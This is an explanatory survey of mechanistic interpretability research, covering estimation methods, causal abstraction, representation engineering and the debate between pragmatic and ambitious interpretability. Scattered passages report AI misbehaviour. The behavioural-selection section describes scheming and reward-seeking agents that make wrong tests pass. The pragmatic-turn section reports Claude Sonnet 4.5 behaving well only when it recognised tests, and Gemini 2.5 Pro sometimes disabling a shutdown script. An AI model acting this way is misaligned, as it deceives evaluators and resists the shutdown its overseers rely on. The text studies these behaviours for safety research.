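Tracking higher orders takes more computation but gives a better estimate. For a network of width n and a small enough target error ε, the best version takes time proportional to n/ε², compared with n²/ε² for sampling. Wu and colleagues proved this for networks with a fixed number of layers, random weights and polynomial nonlinearities. In experiments on ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, their methods beat sampling over computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, sometimes by a factor of more than 100.

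The advantage is even greater for rare events. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the method sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N with an error below 30%, using about as much arithmetic as N samples require. That many samples would probably not include the event even once. But the method often takes longer to run than sampling because the researchers haven't optimised it for real hardware.

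It also breaks down as networks get deeper, as the Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* acknowledges. The challenge is a public contest to find a better method. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) describes a stage that opened in June with 32-layer networks, four times as deep as those in the warm-up. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) reports an error score 4.2 times lower than that of random sampling on the public test networks. But this entry still ran each network on a fixed, carefully spaced set of inputs instead of random ones, so it doesn't show that reading the weights alone works at this depth.

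The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants estimates that are "mechanistic", a word it has not formally defined. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* gives the working rule of never assuming that unseen behaviour resembles behaviour already seen. Suppose we expect a network's average output to be 0, then run it on 100 of its million possible inputs and get 1 every time. A sampler would estimate the average as 1. The mechanistic estimator in ARC's *Competing with sampling* counts only the inputs it has checked, so it raises its estimate to 0.0001, unless something in the weights shows that the other inputs also produce 1.

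### Trained networks are much harder

Random weights help the method because they keep departures from a bell curve small and predictable. Training can make a few specific departures important, and the method would then need information about which ones to track. ARC reports substantial progress, but not a full solution, for networks with one hidden layer in which only the output weights are trained.

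The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* (2026), a collection of models trained on simple tasks, shows how hard this is even for tiny networks. One task is to find the position of the second-largest number in a list. The smallest of the three models described for this task has 10 weights and handles lists of two numbers. The researchers calculated from its weights that it should make a mistake about once in 13,000 lists, which closely matched its measured error rate. They think they more or less understand the second model, which has 32 weights, but they have not yet managed to understand the third, which has 432 weights and handles lists of ten numbers.

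They learned a good deal about the larger model. One of its neurons tracks the largest number up to a recent point in the list, and others compute the largest number with one entry left out. The researchers used this idea to build a model by hand that was right 99% of the time, compared with 95.3% for the trained model. But they couldn't match most of the trained model's neurons to those of their own model, and they couldn't estimate the trained model's accuracy as efficiently as sampling does. This would count as a partial success by the usual standards of circuit research, but the explanation is incomplete by ARC's standards.

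In earlier work on rare outputs of small trained transformers, methods that used the network's internals beat plain sampling but lost to more sophisticated methods that only ran the network, according to the talk *Low probability estimation*. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), ARC's executive director estimates that the organisation has about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI overtakes human researchers.

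### What makes an accurate account explanatory

"The network outputs 1 when its inputs differ" is a perfectly accurate description of an XOR network, but it doesn't explain how the network works. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, therefore separate two kinds of faithfulness. An account is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. It is explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the network's activations at each layer. They say a mechanistic explanation should have four properties:

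- It is model-level, which means that it concerns the network itself and not the larger system around it.
- It is ontic, which means that it refers to things that exist in the network and not just to whatever gives people a sense of understanding.
- It is causal-mechanistic, which means that it traces the steps from cause to effect.
- It is falsifiable, which means that its predictions could turn out to be wrong.

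The definition of explanatory faithfulness assumes there is an ideal internal explanation to match. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that this explanation is unique, but the results of Méloux and colleagues cast doubt on whether current tests could identify it.

The four properties are also not sufficient. A complete list of the weights has all four and matches every activation, but nobody would learn much from it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that an explanation should compress what it explains, though not all compression helps, since a zip file is shorter than the original but no easier to understand. A companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), points out that compact proofs directly reward accuracy and simplicity, and that more precise explanations allow tighter bounds.

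ARC measures compression in bits of surprise. A check that was as likely to fail as to succeed adds one bit. For the model with 10 weights, checking the signs and sizes of the weights added 14 bits, comparing pairs of coefficients added 4, and finding that two other pairs were almost exactly equal added about 22. The explanation counts as complete if the total, about 40 bits, is no more than the amount of selection that training needed to find the weights. The researchers think this is plausible here. The same case-by-case analysis of a much deeper network would need more bits than the weights contain, so it could be perfectly accurate and still not count as full understanding.

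Requiring an explanation to produce only one correct number is too easy a test, because the explanation could simply state that number. This was possible in an early version of ARC's goal, where the number was the network's average output. The current version requires the estimator to do well on average over many randomly chosen questions about the network, so that memorising one answer is not enough.

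However, ARC doesn't require a person to understand the result. Its explanations could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible, as long as an algorithm can use them. ARC describes its approach as ambitious and mechanistic, "but perhaps not as 'interpretability'". Ayonrinde and Jaburi think mechanistic interpretability depends on a more hopeful conjecture, that people can understand the algorithms that networks learn when they generalise. They call this the principle of explanatory optimism.

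## Top-down theory and how it differs

The alternative to bottom-up explanation is top-down theory, but people use these terms for two different contrasts.

In *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) distinguish bottom-up from top-down research by level. They describe bottom-up research as taking a network apart into its smallest elements and working up to behaviour, and top-down research as looking in the network for representations and operations that people have defined in advance. Simon and colleagues distinguish theories by order instead, calling a theory bottom-up if it starts from first-principles mathematics and top-down if it starts from an observed regularity and then tries to explain it.

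Circuit analysis works at the level of single neurons and weights, but researchers find a feature before they explain how it arises. In InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues found curve detectors by observation rather than by derivation, then worked out how the weights produce them.

| | Derived from assumptions | Observed, then explained |
|---|---|---|
| Starts from small parts | Waves in modular addition, derived from gradient flow | Circuits in InceptionV1 |
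| Starts from the whole | What an ideal learner would predict | Scaling laws |

A topic can also move between top-down and bottom-up theory. Simon and colleagues count the edge of stability as top-down because experiments showed the sharpness hovering near 2/η before anyone could explain why. The later explanation, called the central flow, starts from the update rule.

### Starting from a concept

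Representation engineering starts from a concept that people already have. Andy Zou and colleagues introduced it in 2023, and *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a top-down approach that locates and edits a model's internal representations of concepts. The simplest version finds a direction for honesty the same way as one for plural subjects, by comparing average activations on honest and dishonest answers. Measuring new activations along this direction should show when the model is honest, and adding the direction to the activations should make its answers more honest.

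Top-down theory assumes that the model has something corresponding to a given concept and that a direction captures it. It can yield useful predictions without explaining any circuit. In subliminal learning, for example, Blank and colleagues almost stopped a teacher's preference from passing to the student by removing a single direction.

But the direction may track something else that differs between the two sets of texts. If the honest answers happened to be shorter, the direction would partly represent length. Even a correct location may be a poor guide to where to intervene. Vilas and colleagues cite work on factual recall in which finding the layers that carried a fact did not show where to edit it. They think this may have happened because the work explained the mechanism only partly, identifying the layers but not the operation they perform.

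### Laws for the whole network

Scaling laws don't describe a network's internals. Within a family of architectures, the loss on new data falls as a power law in computation, dataset size and network size. Suppose every tenfold increase in computation cuts the loss by 10%. A model with a loss of 3.0 would then reach 2.7 with ten times the computation and 2.43 with a hundred times. Researchers can use the measured losses of smaller models to predict the loss of a larger one before training it.

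A scaling law doesn't show which mechanisms the larger model will contain, or why the loss falls by 10% and not 20%. According to Simon and colleagues, no theory can reliably predict the law's exponent for realistic networks. Some candidate explanations rest on the structure of the data and others on superposition, and the architecture and optimiser may matter too.

Other regularities have been easier to explain. In 2020, Papyan and colleagues measured trained image classifiers and found that, by the end of training, the last hidden layer gives nearly the same activations for all images of the same class. The class averages also spread out evenly, so that with three classes they lie 120 degrees apart. Researchers later derived this arrangement, called neural collapse, from the usual classification loss and a little weight decay.

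Simon and colleagues warn that most overall quantities don't follow a simple law, or don't appear to until someone plots them against the right variable. Confidence in a law found this way also depends on how wide a range of networks people have checked it on.

### Predicting motives from what training rewards

The behavioural selection model predicts an AI's motives from the patterns of reasoning its training would reinforce. Being motivated by X means only that the AI tends to choose actions it expects to lead to X, whether or not anything inside the network looks like a motive.

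Suppose a coding agent earns one point for every test its program passes, and 2 of the 20 tests are wrong. An agent that only wants to write correct code fails the two wrong tests and earns 18 points. Three other kinds of agent can earn all 20:

- A reward-seeker wants the points themselves.
- A schemer wants something that it can get only after training, such as long-term power, and earns the points so that training preserves its influence.
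- A patchwork of narrow habits, such as "make every test pass", adds up to the same behaviour.

The model therefore predicts pressure away from the motive the developers intended, but not which of the other three will develop. All three produce the same behavior in training, so selection cannot separate them. Which one develops depends on priors, which in this model include the habits a network acquires in pretraining and how easily it can represent each motive. For instance, a schemer may need extra reasoning to connect its goal to the task, but many possible long-term goals would produce a schemer.

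The three can still behave differently in other situations. If developers offer a high reward for an obviously harmful action, a reward-seeker should take it, while a schemer might refuse to avoid being caught. Tests like this could distinguish some of the motives without examining the network's internals, though a careful enough schemer could pass.

The model's biggest weakness is that it covers what selection favours but not the path training takes. If training punishes a clumsy form of cheating early on, the agent may never try a subtler form that would have earned more reward. As in the toy models of reinforcement learning, training can't strengthen behaviour that never occurs. The model is also hard to test, because researchers can always attribute an unexpected motive to the priors.

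### Ten variables in place of 4.8 million weights

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) develops a method that falls between the top-down and bottom-up levels. It follows the gradients of ten invented variables through training, rather than those of the network's weights.

The researchers trained agents to find an object, such as a red cross, in a maze. They then trained some of the agents on another object. Afterwards, they put each agent in mazes containing two objects, including colours and shapes it had never seen, and recorded which object it reached first. Each agent's choices were mostly consistent, although nothing in training required this. The researchers fitted a score to every object for each agent, and could use the scores to predict the more frequent choice in about 90% of the pairs they had left out of the fitting.

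The method, latent policy gradients, predicts the choices from the training history. It assigns a value to each of ten features (four colours and six shapes), and an object's value is the sum of its features' values. Training on a goal raises the values of that goal's features until their sum reaches a ceiling, and some features gain faster than others.

Suppose the ceiling is 5 and shapes gain value four times as fast as colours. Training the agent on a red cross gives "red" a value of 1 and "cross" a value of 4. If the agent then trains on a red diamond, the object starts with a value of 1 from "red", so it can gain only 4 more. "Red" gains 0.8 and "diamond" gains 3.2.

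| Training goals | Value of "red" | Value of "cross" | Value of "diamond" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Red diamond | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.8 | 4 | 3.2 |

The last row reproduces three patterns that Brown and Young found in real agents. The old goal's shape keeps its value, the shared colour becomes more valuable, and the new shape gains less than it would have without the earlier training. In this example, the agent would choose a blue cross about 2.2 times as often as a blue diamond, even though it had trained on diamonds more recently.

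In the full method, training on one feature can also change the value of another. The method has 57 adjustable settings, shared by all 298 agents, whereas each agent's network has 4.8 million weights. With settings fitted only to agents trained on one goal, it successfully predicted the preferences of agents trained on two. This is much better evidence than a good fit to the original agents, because it tests the method on a new kind of training history.

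However, a version that ignored the order of the goals did almost as well, so the method may not yet capture the effects of order properly. Brown and Young also tested only one type of network, one training algorithm and one kind of maze. They estimated the rates at which features gain value by fitting them to the agents' choices. A bottom-up account would have to derive those rates from the network's architecture and updates.

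### In-context learning explained twice

In-context learning is one of the few abilities that researchers have explained in detail from both the bottom up and the top down. The circuit account explains part of it with induction heads, which find an earlier match for the current token and copy what followed. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) instead uses rational analysis, a method from cognitive science that explains behaviour as the best possible response to the data, given limits on computation.

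In one of their experiments, a transformer sees balls drawn from an urn and has to predict the next one. Each training sequence comes from one of a fixed set of urns, each with its own mixture of balls. There are two ideal ways to make the prediction:

- A memorising predictor knows all the training urns. It works out how likely each one is to have produced the draws so far, and averages their mixtures accordingly.
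- A generalising predictor assumes that any mixture is possible and relies on the proportions drawn so far.

Suppose there are two training urns, one with 90% red balls and one with 20%. The model receives 100 draws from a new urn, and half are red. The generalising predictor gives red a probability of 50% on the next draw. The memorising predictor assigns almost all probability to the urn with 20% red balls, so it gives red a probability of about 20%. The memorising predictor does better on the training urns, though.

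The transformers behaved like one of these predictors or like a mixture of the two. With many urns, they generalised. With a moderate number, they generalised at first but switched to memorising if training went on for long enough. Wurgaft and colleagues describe the balance with one equation:

log-odds of memorising = γ · N^(1−α) · ΔL − ΔK

N is the amount of training. ΔL is how much better memorising predicts the training data than generalising does, and ΔK is how much more complex it is. Each predictor's complexity is estimated from the size of its compressed code and data, then raised to a fitted power β. Early in training, the complexity term dominates and the model generalises. The advantage of memorising grows with N until it outweighs the added complexity, and the model switches to memorising. Adding urns delays the switch by making memorising more complex.

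The switch comes when the two terms are equal:

N = (ΔK / (γ · ΔL))^(1/(1−α))

If α is 0.5, doubling the ratio of ΔK to ΔL makes the switch take four times as long. If the two predictors give nearly the same answers, ΔL is close to zero and the switch may never happen.

Wurgaft and colleagues fit only α, β and γ for each kind of task. On linear regression tasks, the equation accounted for an average of 97% of the variance in the transformers' predictions, without using their weights. It also correctly predicted that the time before the switch would grow faster than the number of urns, although the last two measured points departed from the predicted curve.

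The two accounts come closest on classification, where the model must label an item that appeared with its label earlier in the input. The model can copy the label from the input or recall it from training. The circuit account describes how the copying works, and the Bayesian account predicts when the model is more likely to recall the label.

| Question | Bayesian account | Circuit account |
|---|---|---|
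| Will longer training make the model stop generalising? | Predicts whether and when | No prediction |
| What happens if training includes more tasks? | Predicts a later switch | No prediction |
| What happens if we remove an attention head? | No prediction | Predicts which heads will matter |
| Where in the input does the model find the answer? | No prediction | At the token after the earlier match |

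The Bayesian account's accuracy doesn't show that a transformer contains two separate predictors and something that weighs them, because many circuits could produce the same mixture of predictions. In Ayonrinde and Jaburi's terms, the account is behaviourally faithful, but nobody has shown that it is explanatorily faithful. Wurgaft and colleagues also chose tasks with only two main strategies and fitted the equation to the model's behaviour on the training tasks. Ordinary text probably allows many more strategies, and it would be hard to list them all in advance.

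### Marr's three levels

The neuroscientist David Marr proposed that understanding an information-processing system means answering questions at three levels: what it computes and why, what steps and representations it uses, and which physical parts carry out those steps. To illustrate the levels, He, Achterberg and colleagues use a cash register. The levels also apply to how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59.

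| Level | Cash register | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | Adds prices | Adds two numbers |
| Algorithmic | Adds the digits from right to left, carrying the 1 | Estimates the size of the sum and looks up its last digit, in parallel |
| Implementation | Gears or silicon circuits | MLP neurons, approximated by transcoder features |

An explanation at one level does not determine the explanations at the others. For example, the Clock and the Pizza are different algorithms for the same modular addition, and a mechanical register can follow the same steps as an electronic one.

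Neuroscientists disagree about which level to start from. According to Vilas and colleagues, John Krakauer and colleagues (2017) represent the top-down approach, in which researchers first break a behaviour down into computations and then look for neural processes that could carry them out. György Buzsáki (2020) represents the bottom-up approach, in which researchers first describe and manipulate neural activity thoroughly and then infer its function. Part of the motive for the bottom-up approach was a fear that inaccurate theories of the mind would mislead researchers.

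There is evidence for both top-down and bottom-up approaches. A complete map of the neurons and connections in the tiny worm *C. elegans* did not by itself explain the worm's behaviour. Neuroscientists long knew which brain circuits are involved in speech, but they understood the circuits' functions better only after someone proposed the steps that speech processing requires. Claude's arithmetic, however, is evidence that starting from a theory can mislead. A researcher who assumed that the model used the method taught in schools would have searched for a step that carries the 1, but the attribution graph shows no such step.

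Vilas and colleagues argue that both camps in neuroscience promised too much and that progress requires working at several levels at once. They also point out that bottom-up research makes assumptions too. Researchers have to decide which parts to record, which behaviours to study and what counts as a part, and they disagree about whether the parts should be neurons or features.

### How the levels constrain each other

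Findings at one level can rule out explanations at another. For example, the limits of a single layer rule out any algorithm in which Claude adds two digits in one step.

A hypothesis about the algorithm can also constrain how the network might implement it. Vilas and colleagues use the example of factual recall, which they define as completing a triple such as (France, capital, ?). One possible algorithm raises the scores of all words associated with France, such as "Paris" and "euro", and of all words associated with capitals, such as "Paris" and "Rome". It then adds the scores and picks the word with the highest total. Researchers can then look for parts of the network that recognise "France" and add a set of associated words. MLP layers are plausible candidates, because the weights into a neuron can detect a pattern and the weights out of it can write the associated information.

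Causal abstraction turns the link between levels into a precise condition. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, define it for a detailed system, such as a network, and a simpler one, such as an algorithm. A translation converts states of the network into states of the algorithm and matches changes in one with changes in the other. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if

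translation of (the network's run after a change) = the algorithm's run after the matching change

for every change that the translation covers. The two must agree about what would happen under interventions as well as about what normally happens.

One of their examples is a small network with four inputs, each 0 or 1. The algorithm checks whether the first two inputs are equal, checks whether the last two are equal, and outputs 1 if the two checks agree. In the network, the first check corresponds to a pair of hidden units:

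ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

Both units in a pair are zero exactly when the two inputs they compare are equal. On the input 1, 0, 1, 1, the first check fails and the second succeeds, so the algorithm outputs 0. Suppose we replace the activations of the first pair of units with their values on an input that starts 1, 1. Both units become zero, which means "equal". Under the algorithm, the two checks now agree and the answer should change to 1. The network's answer does change.

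This replacement is ordinary activation patching. Causal abstraction adds a prediction, based on the proposed algorithm, of what the patch should do. If the prediction fails, that is evidence against the algorithm, not just against the importance of a part.

An explanation can meet the condition without being useful. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that every circuit is trivially an interpretation of itself. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that exact agreement between the levels doesn't show where the network represents each variable. A stricter version, constructive abstraction, therefore assigns each of the algorithm's variables a separate set of units.

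### When any network matches any algorithm

That stricter version works only if each variable has its own neurons, and superposition makes this unlikely. Researchers therefore use an alignment map to rewrite a layer's activations in new coordinates, then patch in those coordinates. In distributed alignment search, the map is usually a rotation, and gradient descent adjusts it until patching has the effects the algorithm predicts.

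The choice of allowed maps turns out to be crucial. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be any reversible function, every network matches every algorithm for its task. The proof makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as all texts can.
- Every input produces a different activation at each layer.
- At each layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
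- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The reason is that the map itself can compute the algorithm's answer. Suppose that, under the algorithm, a patch should change the answer to "Juana". Some activation makes the network output "Juana", and an unrestricted map can be chosen so that the patch produces that activation. Since every input has its own activation, the map can handle each case separately, like a lookup table.

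Sutter and colleagues also showed that gradient descent can find such maps. They used the names task, in which a model works out who receives something, and an algorithm that depends on the order in which the names appear. When the map was flexible, language models with random weights matched the algorithm on 100% of the test interventions. These models can't do the task, so the score doesn't show that they use the algorithm. A linear map came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model.

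The proof doesn't guarantee that someone could learn such a map from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. Geiger and colleagues suggest that the question of which maps to allow is best studied together with generalisation and prediction. This gives researchers a way to reject some of these maps. But the maps for random networks passed on held-out examples, so a useful test would have to use inputs that differ more from those used to fit the map.

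The proof doesn't work if only linear maps are allowed, but these maps could miss information that some networks may represent nonlinearly. Linear maps can also produce false matches, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features*. They imagine adding one neuron to a language model that chooses correctly between "is" and "are". The neuron records whether the subject is male or female, but it has no outgoing weights, so it can't affect anything.

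Suppose this neuron outputs −3 for "man" and 3 for "woman", and another direction is −1 for singular subjects and 1 for plural ones. The activation is (−3, −1) for "the man" and (3, −1) for "the woman". A rotation by 45 degrees gives a new coordinate that mixes the two. If we patch only this coordinate from "the woman" into "the man", the activation becomes (0, 2). The second number is now positive, so the model outputs "are". The patch has carried information from an unused neuron into a direction that the model does use, which makes gender falsely appear to control the verb.

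The researchers call this a parasite feature, and found examples with linear maps in real models, on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. The intervention test can therefore rule out an explanation but can't prove one right. In the imagined model, researchers could find the mistake by inspecting the weights, because the gender neuron connects to nothing. In a real model, a direction that tracks gender may affect many later computations, so researchers would have to trace those connections to see whether any influences the verb.

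## Whether bottom-up explanation can reach large models

The most complete explanations so far are of networks that add two numbers or pick the largest of four. The largest language models have terabytes of weights, and researchers disagree about whether the same methods will ever explain these models.

### A terabyte and a paragraph

AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that a person can hold only about a paragraph in mind, or less than a kilobyte, and that nobody could compress a terabyte of weights a billionfold to fit. If that were possible, it adds, engineers could probably have built a far simpler model in the first place. A summary of the main patterns would also leave out the rare cases that no simple rule covers, which are often where the risks lie.

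Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, made a similar argument with two games. A player can avoid ever losing at tic-tac-toe by following three rules, although 255,168 games are possible. Nobody has found a short set of rules for playing Go well, and any short set leaves out a great deal that would improve a player's game. At the time, researchers could not easily compress networks trained on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 parameters. At four bytes each, these take up 400 kilobytes, about as much as a novel, and are much harder to read. Lillicrap and Kording trace the difficulty to the world the networks learn about. For example, people know that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns carry them, but no general principle implies either fact.

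This argument is stronger for facts than for mechanisms. A list of unrelated facts, such as a phone book, can't be summarised, but a general method can be explained briefly even if it covers many cases. The transformer that adds modulo 113 produces 12,769 answers by one method, and an induction head can continue sequences it never saw in training. A large model presumably contains both memorised facts and general methods, and nobody knows in what proportion.

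Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, replies that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists have not given up on. The first part of this reply doesn't answer the objection, because complete access to a network doesn't make an explanation of it any shorter. The comparison with biology is more useful, because biologists can explain how a particular enzyme works even though none of them can summarise a cell in a paragraph.

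Explanations of networks can be local in the same way. Someone who wants to know why a model answered 95 to 36 + 59 needs to understand its addition pathways, but not the information it stores about unrelated topics. In the small language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, only about 205 of 10,000 pieces mattered on an average token.

But a local explanation also implies that the rest of the network doesn't matter for the question, which is hard to establish. Backup heads may take over when researchers remove a part, and Bushnaq and colleagues found that supposedly unimportant pieces could ruin the output in some combinations. Local explanations are therefore better at showing why a model did something than at guaranteeing that it will never do something else, and the objection about rare cases still applies to such guarantees.

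AI Frontiers also cites several disappointing results. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months finding the components that the large model Chinchilla used for one task. When the format of the task changed slightly, those components no longer worked as well. Finding components has since become much faster, as with the circuits of about 200 neurons found in Llama 3.1 8B. Researchers are still uncertain how far an explanation extends beyond the prompts they used to find it.

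### The pragmatic turn

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had stopped pursuing the complete reverse engineering of networks. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives several technical reasons:

- Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and similar methods leave large errors that show no sign of disappearing.
- Networks compensate when researchers remove a part, which makes ablations hard to interpret.
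- Networks with readable weights need too much computation to compete with the leading models.
- The leading models now reason at length, use tools and choose words partly at random, so a single forward pass is only a small part of what they do.

The team now starts from a safety problem and chooses a proxy task, a measurable task on current models that should track progress on the problem. It tries simple methods first, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning.

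Its main example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. On Anthropic's existing tests, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0%, because it had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well during them. The researchers took the difference between the model's activations on two prompts, one suggesting a test and the other a real user. When they subtracted this vector from the model's activations, it misbehaved about 8% of the time. SAE features worked no better than this vector, which came from a single pair of prompts. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the team's decision, Nanda says that aiming for near-complete understanding contributed nothing useful to this result.

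The same case also shows why more understanding would help. Several other vectors stopped the model from mentioning that it was being tested, but didn't bring out the same bad behaviour. A vector can also cause bad behaviour as a side effect. Without knowing what each vector changes, researchers can't be sure that the model would misbehave with real users 8% of the time.

The team's experience with SAEs is better evidence for the pragmatic approach. It spent much of 2024 on them and says it learned little about whether they were useful from reducing their reconstruction error, and more from trying them on tasks. The researchers had expected classifiers built on SAE features to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. SAEs were good at revealing things nobody had thought to look for, such as features that track whether a model knows anything about a person or place. When researchers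 already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change, linear probes and steering vectors worked better.

In another investigation, the team studied Gemini 2.5 Pro's behaviour without looking inside the network. While solving maths problems in a computer terminal, the model sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. Its written reasoning led the researchers to suspect that it was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown came first. When they made clear in the prompt that shutdown took priority, it always complied.

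Google DeepMind describes full reverse engineering as one bet among several and wants to judge it by results on tasks. Potts, who defends interpretability research, wrote in August 2025 that the field still had no success story in safety. When GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, for example, people noticed the problem in its behaviour and fixed it by changing the training and the system prompt.

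### The case for full understanding

Defenders of the ambitious goal of full understanding argue that behaviour alone may not show whether a model is cooperating or only pretending to. They compare behavioural tests to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, and full understanding to using a proper debugger, which can reveal several wrong assumptions at once. They also point out that if nobody knows why a safety method works, it may fail without warning, especially on future models that differ greatly from current ones.

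They add that progress towards full understanding can be measured. A well-known circuit for the names task in GPT-2 has 26 attention heads with 64 channels each, or 1,664 channels in all, and doesn't explain the MLP layers. In the weight-sparse models that Gao and colleagues trained, about half a dozen channels and neurons can explain a behaviour of similar complexity. The comparison favours the newer work, because its models were easier to interpret from the start. Every existing method still scores zero on the strictest tests researchers can devise.

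Some pragmatists reply that nobody could hold all the detail of a large model in mind. They see little difference between ambitious and pragmatic work if the goal is only to answer particular questions more reliably than behavioural tests can. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how long to pursue an explanation that has no immediate use.

The pragmatic approach has its own critics. Methods that examine activations take more work than prompting, but researchers judge both by the same result on a proxy task. They may therefore end a project early if it reveals something new about a network but doesn't beat a simple prompt. Critics also worry about methods in which one language model describes another's activations in words. These descriptions can help an auditor, but they may include inferences that the activations don't contain.

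Google DeepMind responds that a proxy task can itself test understanding. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and other researchers who didn't know the goal had to find it. This answers the objection in principle, if teams choose such tasks even when others seem likely to give quicker results.

Barez and colleagues compare the two approaches with automated interpretability, which uses AI to do the research. The ratings are their own judgements.

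| | Pragmatic | Ambitious | Automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main measure of success | Performance on proxy tasks | Faithful explanations that predict the model's behaviour | Coverage and faithfulness at scale |
| Expected time to impact | Short | Long | Short |
| Ability to scale | High | Low | Medium |
| Robustness to a deceptive model | Medium | High | Low |

The high rating for robustness describes what ambitious methods could offer if they worked on large models. Barez and colleagues note that these methods have still produced results mainly in small, controlled settings.

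### Physics, biology and psychology

Even a complete account of the weights might be too detailed to answer the questions people care about most, such as whether a model is honest. Simon and colleagues reply that deep learning needs several levels of study. They compare their own field, the mathematical theory of training, to physics, mechanistic interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's capabilities, personality and goals to psychology. In their view, interpretability connects the other two.

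The best practical example of bottom-up explanation reaching large models is choosing the learning rate. In a standard transformer, the best learning rate falls as the network gets wider, so a rate tuned on a small model doesn't suit a large one. Theorists worked out how to scale the starting weights and learning rates with width so that networks of different widths train in similar ways. Engineers can then tune the learning rate on a small model and reuse it on a large one, where it is still close to the best value.

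Sceptics reply that one can derive much of this rule from a simple linear network, and that most other results only explain what experiments had already shown. The theory also doesn't try to identify the algorithm that a particular network has learned, so auditors can't use it to audit a model. Biology and psychology have no formal theories comparable to those of physics, so the analogy doesn't show that a theory of training will ever explain a model's goals.

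Subliminal learning is one case in which a low-level calculation helps explain something psychological. The calculation is a theorem about a single gradient step, and it doesn't predict how strong the student model's preference will be.

### Seeing every update without understanding

Researchers can record every update and still not understand how a network learned. In *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, Stein and Raidl (2026) call this learning opacity and attribute it to feedback among the weights and to training's sensitivity to the starting weights and the data.

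The feedback is the coupling that appears even in the four-weight network, where each weight's gradient depends on the others. One can solve the equations for two weights, but nobody can solve them for a realistic network, so researchers have to run experiments and generalise from them. Stein and Raidl warn that such experiments are often biased towards the result the researchers hope to show.

To illustrate sensitivity to the starting point, they use a model of population growth that replaces x with 4x(1 − x) in each generation. After ten generations, x is about 0.53 if it started at 0.51 and about 0.996 if it started at 0.52. They don't claim that training is chaotic in this sense, but they cite a case in which changing only the spread of the random starting weights determined whether a network learned its task at all.

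As evidence that networks are sensitive to their data, they cite Koh and Liang, who altered a single training image so slightly that the change was invisible. Training on the altered image changed the network's predictions on 16 of 30 test images. This is weaker evidence of opacity than it seems, because Koh and Liang designed the alteration using influence functions, which estimate from gradients how a change to the training data will affect predictions.

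Stein and Raidl acknowledge that researchers have an exact description of training. But researchers cannot predict, even roughly, what a choice of starting weights or data will do without running the training. Because the sources of this difficulty are essential to how networks learn, Stein and Raidl conclude that some of it may be irreducible.

They suggest describing training at a coarser level, as ecologists describe populations of predators and prey without following every hunt. Simon and colleagues also favour coarse descriptions, so the main uncertainty is how much these can predict. For modular addition, a coarse theory might predict that a model learns the rotation method without predicting the frequencies it uses, which vary with the starting weights. But the theory would also have to predict when a model learns the Pizza instead of the Clock.

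Lillicrap and Kording would explain a network by its architecture, objective and learning rule instead of its weights. These three can fit in fewer than 100 lines of code. People who know them can build variations of the network for new problems, whereas the trained weights are of little use beyond the task they already perform. Lillicrap and Kording would consider a higher-level description of a trained network useful if programmers could write a powerful network from it without training. The hand-built curve detectors by Cammarata and colleagues meet this standard for one small part of an image classifier.

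An explanation based only on the training recipe is the same for every network trained with that recipe, so it can't explain why one copy of a model prefers wolves and another doesn't. That difference comes from the data, which Lillicrap and Kording agree nobody can convey in a simple way. A person can also read the code without knowing what it will produce, as Stein and Raidl's examples show.

### Explanations made by AI agents

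Lillicrap and Kording suggested in 2019 that a trained network might be impossible for people to understand but not for a superhuman AI. AI agents can now do parts of this research, though they do some steps more reliably than others.

Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, gave agents 84 small circuits with known mechanisms. The agents had to explain each component by forming a hypothesis and testing it with interventions. The best agent put 79% of the 163 components into the right one of five categories. Always choosing the most common category would have scored 44%. The top accuracy for identifying a circuit's overall task was 83%. Agents did worse at describing components in detail, with a top score of 0.59 out of 1.

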